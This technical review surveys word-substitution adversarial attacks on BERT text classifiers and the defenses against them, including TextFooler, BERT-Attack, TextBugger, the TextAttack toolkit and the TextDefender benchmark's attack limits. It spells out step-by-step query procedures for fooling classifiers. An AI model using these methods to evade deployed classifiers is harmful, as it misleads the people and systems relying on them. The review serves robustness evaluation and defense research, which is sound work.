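# Testing text adversarial defenses under common attack settings

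## Word-substitution attacks and the defenses built against them

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or sport and business news. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong but a human reader would still get it right. An image can be altered by shifting every pixel slightly, but a word either changes or stays the same. One of the most widely used attacks on text swaps a few words for near-synonyms. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the rating to negative, with 100% confidence.

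Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published many word-substitution attacks and many methods for training classifiers to withstand them. Researchers chose their own attacks and attack rules for each defense paper, so a difference in scores between two papers could reflect the defenses or only the tests.

### The classifier and its word vectors

The classifier under attack in most of this work is a fine-tuned BERT, a neural network for language from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe its two stages of training in *BERT*. In pre-training, they picked 15% of the word pieces in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence really followed another. In fine-tuning, the user adds one output layer for the task and continues training all the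 parameters on labelled examples. The base version has 110 million parameters, almost all of which come from pre-training.

Every input text begins with a special marker, and the network's final vector for that marker, a list of 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the whole text. The new output layer turns this vector into one score per category, and a standard function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the "confidence" in the example above. An attacker who sees them can tell whether a change is helping well before the attack succeeds.

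The network also represents each input word or word piece as a vector, called its embedding. Researchers train word embeddings separately as well, from records of which words occur near which others; GloVe is a popular ready-made set. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A word's nearest neighbours can therefore include synonyms, but they can also include antonyms, which occur in similar contexts too. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive". If an attacker made either swap in a restaurant review, the review's meaning would change, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

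Counter-fitting corrects word vectors after they have been trained. It has three aims: known antonyms should be at least at right angles to each other, known synonyms should move closer together, and words that were already close should stay close unless there is a reason to separate them. The known pairs, 12,802 of antonyms and 31,828 of synonyms, came from two lexical databases. After the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" no longer included antonyms. They were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Because "afford" is not a synonym, or even an adjective, attacks that use these vectors need further checks to catch such cases.

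A word's synonym set is the list of replacements that an attacker allows for it. Researchers choose its size, and their choices differ widely. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most the eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours. They also checked whether a classifier could be made immune to these substitutions by treating neighbouring words as the same word. This failed because following the chains from neighbour to neighbour put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

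### A greedy attack, step by step

Given a text *x* with true label *y* and a classifier *f*, the attacker looks for a text *x′* such that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and Sim(*x*, *x′*) ≥ ε, where Sim scores how close two texts are in meaning and ε is the lowest acceptable score. Trying every combination of replacements is infeasible, because even twenty words with eight replacements each give 9²⁰ versions, more than ten billion billion. Most attacks therefore search greedily, deciding on one word at a time without revisiting earlier choices.

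*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack procedure that became standard. The attacker cannot see inside the classifier but can submit texts and read its confidence scores. Each submission counts as one query.

1. Submit the original text and note the probability *p* of the true label.
2. Delete each word in turn and submit the shortened text. A word's importance is the resulting drop, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without the word). If the deletion alone flips the label, the rise in the wrong label's probability counts as well. Sort the words by importance and leave out function words such as "the" and "when".
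3. Take the most important word, list its allowed replacements, discard those that break a constraint (a noun for a verb, for instance), and submit the text once with each replacement that remains.
4. If a replacement flips the label, stop: the attack has succeeded. If none does, keep the replacement that most lowers the probability of the true label and go on to the next word. If the words run out first, the attack has failed.

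In the line about the actor, "perfect" mostly determines the sentiment, so it would presumably rank first, and replacing it is enough to fool the classifier. Longer texts take more rounds, but the number of queries stays modest. With *L* words and *K* replacements for each, the attacker needs about *L* queries for the ranking and at most *K* × *L* for the replacements. A failed greedy attack is weak evidence that the classifier is robust, because a combination that the search never tried may still fool it.

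Three attacks of this greedy type recur throughout the later tests. They differ mainly in where the replacements come from.

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, considers up to 50 replacements for a word, taken from its neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It drops any that change the part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate sentence-similarity network. If several of the remaining words flip the predicted label, it uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

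*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack of the same name that mixes misspellings with synonyms. The attack may insert a space into a word, delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a character with a lookalike ("fo0lish") or a keyboard neighbour, or substitute one of the word's five nearest GloVe neighbours. It keeps the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label.

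*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) passes the whole sentence through an ordinary pre-trained BERT and takes BERT's *K* most probable words at each position as candidate substitutes. It then removes function words from the candidates. In sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT's predictions do not separate them from synonyms.

BERT-Attack's replacements fit their surroundings better than words from a list of neighbours that ignores context, but a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. For example, "I like the dog" is as fluent as "I like the cat". BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible to the network for this reason, but acknowledges that some candidates are still antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it.

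### Two datasets, and what the attacks do on them

Most of the figures in this field come from two datasets. AG News contains short news items, each with a title and a description, to be sorted into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. IMDB contains film reviews to be labeled positive or negative. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the study behind the TextDefender benchmark, reports an average length of 44 words for AG News and 208 for IMDB. Length matters because every extra word is another place to attack. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight replacements per word and still counted a median of 10³¹ possible versions of an IMDB review.

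The BERT-Attack team tested their method, TextFooler, and a 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. The 2018 attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and recombines them. The classifiers' clean accuracy (the share of unmodified texts they classify correctly) was 94.2% on AG News and 90.9% on IMDB. The table gives the accuracy under attack (the share of texts still classified correctly after the attack has tried to change each one), the average share of words changed, and the average number of queries per text.

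| Attack | AG News: accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries | IMDB: accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Genetic algorithm | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |

On IMDB, changing about one word in twenty is enough to ruin a good classifier's accuracy. The genetic algorithm searches far longer than the greedy attacks but lowers accuracy much less, probably because it allows fewer replacements per word and filters them with a language model. An undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News can therefore be 51% or 10.6%, depending on the attack. The genetic algorithm's IMDB figure rests on only 50 reviews.

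### Four families of defense

The most direct defense is to train on attack examples. The defender runs an attack on the training texts, adds the altered versions to the training set with their original labels, and retrains the model. This protection is limited because a training set can hold only a small fraction of the possible alterations. Jia and colleagues tried a variant that takes less computation, adding four randomly altered copies of each training text. For one small network on IMDB, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%, but the network still misclassified most of the attacked reviews.

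Synonym-region training tries to cover all the replacements for a word at once. It uses the convex hull of the word and its synonyms, which is the set of all weighted averages of their vectors. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (DNE), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) train on points drawn at random from this region and on nearby points that raise the model's error. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021), which presents a related method called ASCC, argues for using the hull because it is the smallest convex region that includes every allowed substitute, and a looser region would force the model to resist needlessly complex changes. Both methods need a synonym list. Zhou and colleagues also assume that every point inside the hull keeps the word's meaning, although most of those points don't correspond to any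 word.

Embedding-space adversarial training does not use the list. For each training text, it computes the direction in which a small shift of the word vectors would most raise the model's error, shifts them that way, and trains on the result, without changing any actual words. FreeLB is a well-known example. Zhou and colleagues point out that its developers focused on improving accuracy on ordinary text rather than resistance to attacks.

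Unlike the other three kinds of defense, certified defenses can prove that no combination of substitutions within a stated set changes the prediction for a given text. They do this either by computing bounds on what the network can output or by combining its predictions on many randomly altered copies of the text. The proof does not cover attacks that use words outside the stated set.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) divides the field differently and includes methods that detect and correct altered words before the classifier processes them. A spell-checker, for example, would easily catch many of TextBugger's edits, but it would not catch "spotless", which is spelled correctly. The TextDefender study omits these methods and compares defenses from the four families above.

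### Why the published results could not be compared

By 2021, each family of defenses included several methods with encouraging results. Li and colleagues, the TextDefender team, argued that nobody could tell from these results which defense was best, partly because papers used different attack settings. They differed in how the attacker generated synonyms, how many queries it could make, and what share of the words it could change. Many attacks had no cap on changed words and would alter every word in a sentence if necessary. Each of these settings changes the accuracy under attack even when the defense stays the same, so a mediocre defense facing a restricted attacker can outscore a better one facing an unrestricted attacker.

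Most defense papers also tested against very few attacks. A method may hold up well against one attack and poorly against another, which a single result cannot show. Jia and colleagues, for instance, ran only the genetic attack, and their best network kept 75.0% accuracy on IMDB under it. That result warrants caution because, in the table above, the genetic attack left even an undefended BERT with 45.7% accuracy, while TextFooler left it with 13.6%.

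The last and most serious reason is that synonym-region training and nearly all the certified defenses assumed that the defender had the attacker's own synonym list (the TextDefender team name one exception among the certified methods, RanMASK). Jia and colleagues trained their networks against the same eight-neighbour lists from which the genetic attack then took its replacements, and Zhou and colleagues adopted those lists for DNE. The TextDefender team call this assumption unrealistic, because nobody can dictate which synonyms an attacker uses. That seems right about real attackers, but it is a little hard on the certified methods, since a proof has to state what it covers, and Jia and colleagues did so plainly. Still, their 75.0% measures robustness to a list known in advance, not to TextFooler's fifty neighbours or the words that BERT-Attack proposes.

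## Comparing attacks with one part changed at a time

The attacks of 2018 to 2020 differed in several ways at once. When TextFooler scored higher than the genetic attack, the cause could have been a better search, a longer list of replacements or looser rules about meaning, and the published scores didn't show which. Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, a free Python toolkit, partly to answer such questions. It rebuilds published attacks from interchangeable parts, so a researcher can replace only one part and see how the score changes.

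### The four components

In TextAttack, every attack has four components:

- The goal function decides whether a changed text counts as a success. Against a classifier, the usual goal is any wrong label (an "untargeted" attack), but it can also be one particular wrong label. Against a translation program, it can be an output that shares no word with the original translation. The goal function also scores the texts that have not succeeded yet, so that the search can tell which ones come closest.
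- The transformation produces candidate texts, for example by replacing a word with one of its neighbours in a set of word vectors.
- The constraints reject candidates that break a rule, such as a minimum similarity in meaning.
- The search method chooses which of the remaining candidates to submit to the classifier, and in what order.

The transformation and the constraints together define the search space, the set of all changed texts the attack may use. The search method determines only how thoroughly and quickly the attack explores that set.

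A recipe in TextAttack is a ready-made combination of the four components. The table lists the components of three attacks from the previous section, using the settings that Morris and colleagues reported in 2020. All three attacks succeed if the model predicts any wrong label, and none may replace function words or change the same word twice.

| | TextFooler | Genetic attack | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
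| Transformation | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | 48 words that BERT predicts for the position |
| Word-level constraints | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5; same part of speech | Squared distance of at most 0.5 | None |
| Sentence-level constraints | Sentence similarity of at least 0.84 (angular) | A language model keeps the 4 likeliest candidates at each position | Sentence similarity of at least 0.2 (cosine) |
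| Limit on words changed | None | 20% | 40% |
| Search method | Greedy, with words ranked by deletion | Genetic algorithm, 60 texts, up to 20 rounds | Greedy, with words ranked by masking |

TextFooler's word-level limit is much looser than the genetic attack's, although both use a threshold of 0.5. TextFooler accepts a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack allows a squared distance of at most 0.5. For unit vectors at an angle θ, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the genetic attack's limit requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

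TextFooler's settings are looser than a short description suggests. The original paper sets the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement at 0.7, but the recipe uses 0.5. The part-of-speech rule lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The recipe checks sentence meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a passage into a single vector, and the 0.84 threshold allows an angle of about 29 degrees between two vectors. The check covers only a 15-word window and skips shorter texts, so it would never apply to the five-word line about the actor. On longer texts, it compares each new version with the previous one, so many small changes, each within the limit, can add up to a text far from the original.

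In 2020 the toolkit came with 16 recipes and 82 pre-trained models. The models covered all nine tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. To attack a model of their own, users only need to write a short wrapper that accepts a list of texts and returns the model's predictions, as Morris and colleagues explain in a later paper on the toolkit's design.

OpenAttack, a toolkit from Tsinghua University, appeared around the same time as TextAttack, serves much the same purpose, and has about as many attacks. Its design depends less on searching through word swaps, so it can also include attacks that rewrite a whole sentence. It supports both Chinese and English. TextAttack added Chinese attacks later, in version 0.3.9 according to its *Releases*. The experiments in the rest of this section all used TextAttack.

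### How closely the recipes match the published attacks

A recipe is a reconstruction, so it may behave differently from the original program. Morris and colleagues ran five of their recipes and compared the attack success rates (the share of attacked texts on which the attack changes a correct prediction to a wrong one) with those in the original papers. The two rates were within three percentage points of each other in 9 of the 18 cases with a published figure, and between 4 and 24 points apart in the other 9.

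The TextFooler recipe came close to the original paper's success rate against BERT on one dataset but not on two others. It succeeded on 88.7% of short film-review sentences, where the paper reported 86.7%. On AG News it succeeded on 79.5%, compared with a reported 86.7%, and on IMDB it succeeded on 100%, compared with 85.0%. The IMDB run covered only 100 reviews, because some of the other attacks needed more than four days for 1,000, but the small sample doesn't explain a 15-point gap.

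The gap is largest for the genetic attack. The original paper reported 97.0% success on IMDB against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, while TextAttack reached 73.0%. Morris and colleagues had expected a lower figure because they ran a faster version of the attack with a stricter language-model check. The share of words changed also fell, from 14.7% to 4.0%.

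They give reasons for two other differences. The first involves BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT. The original LSTM had been trained with counter-fitted vectors, which made it harder to fool with synonyms, but this doesn't explain the 13-point gap on BERT itself. The second involves an attack based on particle swarm optimization, a search method described below. For this attack, the toolkit merged three synonym lists into one. Morris and colleagues call the result "slightly more successful", which fits most of the comparisons, but on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, success rose from 78.9% to 91.8%.

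The recipes also ran against TextAttack's own models, not the ones in the original papers, so some of the differences may come from the classifiers. An attack's published success rate is therefore not a safe baseline for a new experiment, even if the experiment uses an attack with the same name. To compare two attacks, a researcher has to run both on the same model.

### Five ways to search the same space

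Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, used the toolkit to separate the search method from the search space. They objected that researchers who proposed a new search method usually changed the transformation or the constraints as well. They cite a 2019 paper that claimed its sampling method beat the genetic algorithm, but that paper had also dropped the constraints that protect the meaning of the text.

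If a text has *W* words and each has *T* possible replacements, every position offers *T* + 1 options, counting the original word. That makes (*T* + 1)^*W* texts, and subtracting the unchanged one leaves (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1. Yoo and colleagues compared five ways of searching this space:

- Greedy search with importance ranking is the procedure described step by step in the previous section.
- Plain greedy search has no ranking. In each round it tries every replacement at every position, keeps the single best change and starts again.
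- Beam search does the same but keeps the *b* best texts after each round instead of one.
- The genetic algorithm keeps a population of *p* texts for up to *g* rounds. In each round it combines pairs of them and improves one randomly chosen word in each result.
- Particle swarm optimization also keeps a population. For each text it tries replacements at every position and picks one of the results at random, with a preference that the search itself controls. It then mixes the text with the best version found so far for that member and with the best in the whole population.

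The search methods differ widely in how their query counts grow with text length. Importance ranking goes through each position once. Plain greedy search goes through all the positions again in every round, and there can be as many rounds as words, so its query count grows with the square of the length. The last column shows roughly how many queries each method needs for a 100-word text with ten replacements per word, a beam width of 8, and the population of 60 and limit of 20 rounds that Yoo and colleagues used.

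| Search method | Queries grow with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with importance ranking | *W* × *T* | 1,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | *g* × *p* × *T* | 12,000 |
| Plain greedy | *W*² × *T* | 100,000 |
| Beam search | *b* × *W*² × *T* | 800,000 |
| Particle swarm | *g* × *p* × *W* × *T* | 1,200,000 |

Actual attacks need far fewer queries, since they stop at the first success and the constraints remove many replacements.

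Yoo and colleagues ran each method in three search spaces. The first took replacements from counter-fitted neighbours and required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement. The second used WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms. The third used HowNet, which describes each word by basic units of meaning, so that words with the same units can replace each other. All three spaces required the same part of speech and a sentence-level similarity of at least 0.9, although the WordNet space measured sentence similarity with a different tool.

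They also had to fix two of the methods, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm. In the original code, the step that mixes two texts could produce one that broke the constraints. Without an added check, these methods would have searched a larger space than the others.

The table shows the results for 1,000 Yelp reviews and a fine-tuned BERT that labels them positive or negative. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of queries per successful attack.

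| Search method | Counter-fitted neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
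| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Attack success varies more with the search space than with the search method. TextFooler's search, a greedy method that ranks words by the effect of deleting them, succeeds on 33.7%, 54.3% or 91.9% of the same reviews, depending on the search space. When the space is fixed to counter-fitted neighbours, success ranges from 29.9% to 47.2% across search methods.

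The comparison between spaces is harder to interpret than the one between search methods. Switching from counter-fitted neighbours to HowNet changes the source of the words and also removes the 0.9 limit on word similarity, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes. Yoo and colleagues left out the limit because many HowNet and WordNet words might have no vector, and they assumed that words from a curated database would be close enough in meaning. They didn't check this with human readers, so the 91.9% may include many texts whose meaning had changed.

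The search method still makes some difference. In the space of counter-fitted neighbours, particle swarm broke 13.5 percentage points more of the reviews than TextFooler's greedy search did. At least that share of the reviews therefore survived the greedy search even though a successful adversarial version existed within the rules. Particle swarm used 20,279 queries per successful attack, compared with 189 for TextFooler's search. These counts exclude failed attacks, which usually take more queries because they continue until the search has nothing left to try.

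Beam search and particle swarm both need many queries, but beam search uses them more efficiently. Across the datasets and models, particle swarm needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search of width 8, for a success rate only 1.2% higher. That average excludes one extreme case; including it raises the ratio to 10.8. The genetic algorithm did worse, using more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and achieving a higher success rate in just one.

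Raw query counts can overstate how many classifier calls a population-based search needs, because these methods often return to texts they have already tried. When Morris and colleagues attacked BERT on 100 film-review sentences, particle swarm averaged 3,745 queries per text, of which 3,080 were repeats, and the genetic algorithm averaged 1,029, of which 736 were repeats. TextAttack avoids repeat calls by storing the classifier's answers, and an attacker could do the same.

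The choice of search method matters less on short texts when the rules for replacing words are strict. With counter-fitted neighbours, every method succeeded on between 18.3% and 20.1% of the SNLI examples. A short sentence has so few permitted replacements that even a crude search finds most of the adversarial examples that exist. Plain greedy search needed only 7 queries per success, while greedy search with deletion-based ranking needed 22, because the ranking took more queries than it saved. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and greedy search with importance ranking for anything longer than a few sentences.

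A weaker search also changes more of the text. On the Yelp reviews that every search method broke with counter-fitted neighbours, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, while greedy search ranked by deletion changed 6.9%. If a test caps the share of words changed, greedy search may therefore fail on some reviews that beam search would break within the cap.

### TextFooler and the genetic attack under equal constraints

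The paper that introduced TextFooler reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's paper had, for instance 99.7% compared with 97.0% for LSTMs on IMDB. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked whether the improvement came from the search or from the constraints. They combined each search method with the same constraints and attacked BERT on 1,000 film-review sentences, first using TextFooler's own constraints and then a much stricter set that they had tuned to human ratings of meaning.

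| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy (TextFooler) | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search performs better in both comparisons. TextFooler's search therefore cannot explain its higher reported success, which Morris and colleagues attribute to looser constraints. As an example, they give the word-similarity limits, which are 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for the genetic attack. Looser constraints probably also explain much of the gap between the two attacks in the previous section's table.

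The genetic search's lead is small, though, at about 14 texts in a thousand under the stricter constraints. In the same paper, Morris and colleagues also report a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler against BERT on the same dataset, 4.5 points below the 91.1% in this comparison. That gap is larger than the one between the two search methods. Tightening the constraints had a much clearer effect, lowering both success rates by more than 80 points.

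This result agrees with the search benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, where the genetic algorithm also beat greedy search ranked by deletion in 14 of 15 comparisons. The genetic algorithm did poorly in that benchmark because plain greedy search and beam search often did as well or better with fewer queries.

TextFooler's search does have an advantage in speed, which success rates don't measure. The genetic algorithm needed about 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many under the stricter ones. When attacking thousands of texts, or generating new attack examples throughout training, this saving can easily outweigh a success rate a few points lower.

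### Settings that remain the user's choice

TextAttack is still maintained. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks software repositories, listed the last code change as July 2024, but version 0.3.11 came out in August 2026. The toolkit's download page now lists 21 recipes. Morris and colleagues advise there against comparing recipes "out of the box", because the original attacks set their constraints in different ways and at different thresholds.

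Even a single recipe can change between versions of TextAttack. The 2020 recipe for BERT-Attack used 48 candidate words at each position, as in the original paper. According to the current documentation, the default is 8 because the attack was too slow. For a text of 20 words, before any constraints apply, this reduces the search space from 49²⁰ to 9²⁰ texts, a factor of about 500 trillion. A classifier could therefore look more robust to BERT-Attack only because its owner had updated the toolkit.

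Other changes corrected mistakes. Version 0.2.15 of TextAttack, according to its notes, fixed a bug that had made the reported number of queries too low. It also fixed one that had caused the component that takes replacements from a language model to try the least probable words first. The same version changed the default settings for TextBugger. Readers need to know which version produced a robustness score from these years, and they can't learn that from a paper that names only the recipe.

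A complete list of settings would make such a score reproducible, but it would not show that the settings were sensible. TextAttack can run an attack with a word-similarity limit of 0.5 or 0.9, and the success rate may be 91% or 11% depending on that choice. Researchers still have to decide how much a replacement may differ from the original word, how many words the attacker may change and how many queries it may make.

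## The limits TextDefender sets for attackers and defenders

Li and colleagues, the TextDefender team, ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack against every defense they compared, holding the attacks to the same four limits each time. The defenses had to follow two rules, one about synonym lists and one about how a defense may combine several predictions.

### Four limits on the attacker

- Sentence similarity: the changed text must score at least 0.84 against the original on the Universal Sentence Encoder.
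- Synonyms: the attacker may consider at most 50 replacements for a word.
- Words changed: the attacker may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
- Queries: the attacker may make at most 50 queries for each word in the text.

For texts of average length, the last two limits work out as follows.

| | AG News (44 words) | IMDB (208 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Words the attacker may change | 13 | 20 |
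| Queries the attacker may make | 2,200 | 10,400 |

An IMDB review is almost five times as long as a news item, but the attacker may change only seven more words in it.

The query limit equals the largest number of replacements that a greedy attack could try, 50 for each word. In practice, the attack needs far fewer queries. Ranking the words of a 44-word text takes 44 queries, and trying 50 replacements for each of 13 words takes another 650, for a total of 694. The total rises if the attack spends queries on words where no replacement helps. In the published results, the average ranged from 307 to 662 queries per text on AG News and from 412 to 2,372 on IMDB, depending on the attack and the defense. The query limit therefore does little to restrict the three greedy attacks and mainly affects slower searches.

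The similarity limit of 0.84 comes from TextFooler, but its exact meaning is uncertain. Li and colleagues describe the score as a cosine, which would allow an angle of about 33 degrees between the two sentence vectors. In TextAttack's TextFooler recipe, 0.84 is an angular score that allows about 29 degrees. Both are much stricter than BERT-Attack's original cosine limit of 0.2. The stricter limit may explain why BERT-Attack left an undefended BERT with 27.2% accuracy on AG News here, compared with 10.6% in its own paper. It can't be the whole explanation, because on IMDB the attack left accuracy lower here than in its own paper, at 5.8% instead of 11.4%.

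### Values chosen on an undefended model

Li and colleagues used experiments to set only two of the four limits, the number of synonyms and the share of words changed. They ran five greedy attacks on an undefended BERT: the three named above, a synonym attack called PWWS, and DeepWordBug, which makes typos. They varied one limit at a time. On AG News, for example, they held the share of words changed at 30% and raised the number of synonyms. Accuracy under attack fell more and more slowly and hardly changed beyond 50 synonyms, so they set the limit at 50.

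The limit was meant to keep the quality of replacements high, since a word rarely has 50 true synonyms. The curves show that a limit of 50 reduces attack success only a little, but they don't measure whether the fiftieth replacement is a good synonym.

A curve can also flatten because the model classifies few of the attacked texts correctly, which leaves the attacker little to gain. On IMDB, the three main attacks cut the undefended BERT's accuracy to between 5.3% and 10.3%, so looser limits could have lowered it very little. If a defended model still classifies 40% of the attacked reviews correctly, looser limits could lower its accuracy much further, and changing a twenty-first word might be enough to fool it on some of those reviews. Li and colleagues published no such curves for defended models, so the size of this effect is unknown. Limits that are too tight would make the defenses look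 stronger than they are, and probably not all by the same amount. This is less of a concern for AG News, where the undefended model kept between 19.1% and 27.2% accuracy and the attacks could still have lowered it further.

For their attacks, Li and colleagues took most replacement words from GloVe neighbours when choosing the limits, but took them from counter-fitted vectors in the final tests. More synonyms may stop helping at a different point for each source.

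### Two rules for defenders

No defense may use the attacker's synonym list. Some defenses can't train without one, so Li and colleagues gave them a list built from ordinary GloVe vectors, while the attackers' lists came from counter-fitted vectors. These defenses score much better when they share the attacker's list.

The attackers' and defenders' separate synonym lists still overlap. The attackers' vocabulary contains 69.70% of the words in the defenders' set, and for these words the attackers' lists include 73% of the defenders' synonyms. But a defense depends on the share of the attacker's replacements that it has trained on, which could be much lower. If a defender lists eight synonyms for a word and 73% of them are among the attacker's 50, the defender has covered about six of the 50.

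Training on attack examples may get around this rule. It requires the defender to know the attack algorithm in advance, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the defender may learn the attacker's replacements from the examples without seeing the list.

The other rule concerns ensemble defenses, which classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the results. Li and colleagues average the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, over 100 copies on AG News and 16 on IMDB. Combining the predicted labels by vote instead makes these defenses look far more robust. This is partly because the copies usually get the same label, so the probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, and an attacker who looks for small drops in confidence finds none. Li and colleagues expect voting to help in real use as well, but they recommend averaging for comparisons because nobody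 had yet published an effective attack on voting.

### What a failed attack proves

Let *S*(*x*) be the set of all changed texts that the limits allow for a text *x*. A classifier is robust on *x* only if it labels every text in *S*(*x*) correctly. Its worst-case accuracy over *N* test texts is

*A* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ min { 1[*f*(*x′*) = *y*ᵢ] : *x′* in *S*(*x*ᵢ) },

where the square bracket equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An attack tries only some members of *S*(*x*), so accuracy under attack is an upper bound: the worst-case accuracy on those texts may be lower but can't be higher. For a 44-word news item with 50 replacements per word and 13 permitted changes, there are about 6 × 10³² possible texts before the similarity check. The attacker may try 2,200 of them.

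A more thorough search would bring the bound closer to the true value. Li and colleagues tried the genetic algorithm and particle swarm, but dropped both because the attacks were slow and did poorly within the query limit. In the search benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, particle swarm succeeded on many reviews that survived TextFooler's greedy search, which suggests that Li and colleagues may have missed some successful attacks by dropping it. But particle swarm used about 20,000 queries per success, nearly twice what TextDefender allows for an average IMDB review.

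Li and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that almost no model stays accurate against a massive number of queries, so allowing that many would be unfair to defenders. Whether that is a good reason depends on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, contrasts two examples. In the first, someone attacks a spam detector without direct access to the model. In the second, the vision system of a self-driving car is tested to measure its worst-case robustness. A query limit makes sense for the spam detector, but in a worst-case measurement, an error that takes 20,000 queries to find counts as much as any other.

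The three remaining attacks each give an upper bound, and the lowest is the closest to the true value. Li and colleagues report each attack's results separately. The table shows their AG News results for an undefended BERT and three defenses, and adds the lowest figure for each model. RanMASK is a certified defense that hides random words, and FreeLB++ is the team's modification of FreeLB.

| Defense | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | Lowest |
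|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 19.1% |
| Training on attack examples | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 37.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 41.8% |

FreeLB++ is 13.6 points ahead of RanMASK under TextFooler but 7.7 points behind it under BERT-Attack. Its lowest figure is still the best of the four, but by only 3.2 points, and with 1,000 test texts each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Counting a text as robust only if it survives all three attacks would give a better estimate, which might be well below 41.8%, but the published tables don't contain enough information to calculate it.

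Even an exhaustive search would cover only the texts in the test set. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) first turned test texts into similar natural sentences, then looked for a single synonym swap that changed the prediction. They found vulnerable sentences in 96.0% to 99.8% of attempts, on both ordinary and robustly trained models.

### How image researchers test defenses

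Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem and went further towards solving it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores.

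AutoAttack has no settings for users to tune, because badly tuned attacks had made weak models look strong. One model produced such large logits that the computer rounded nearly all its gradients to zero, and the standard attack failed. Dividing the logits by a constant changes no prediction, but it made the attack much more effective. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

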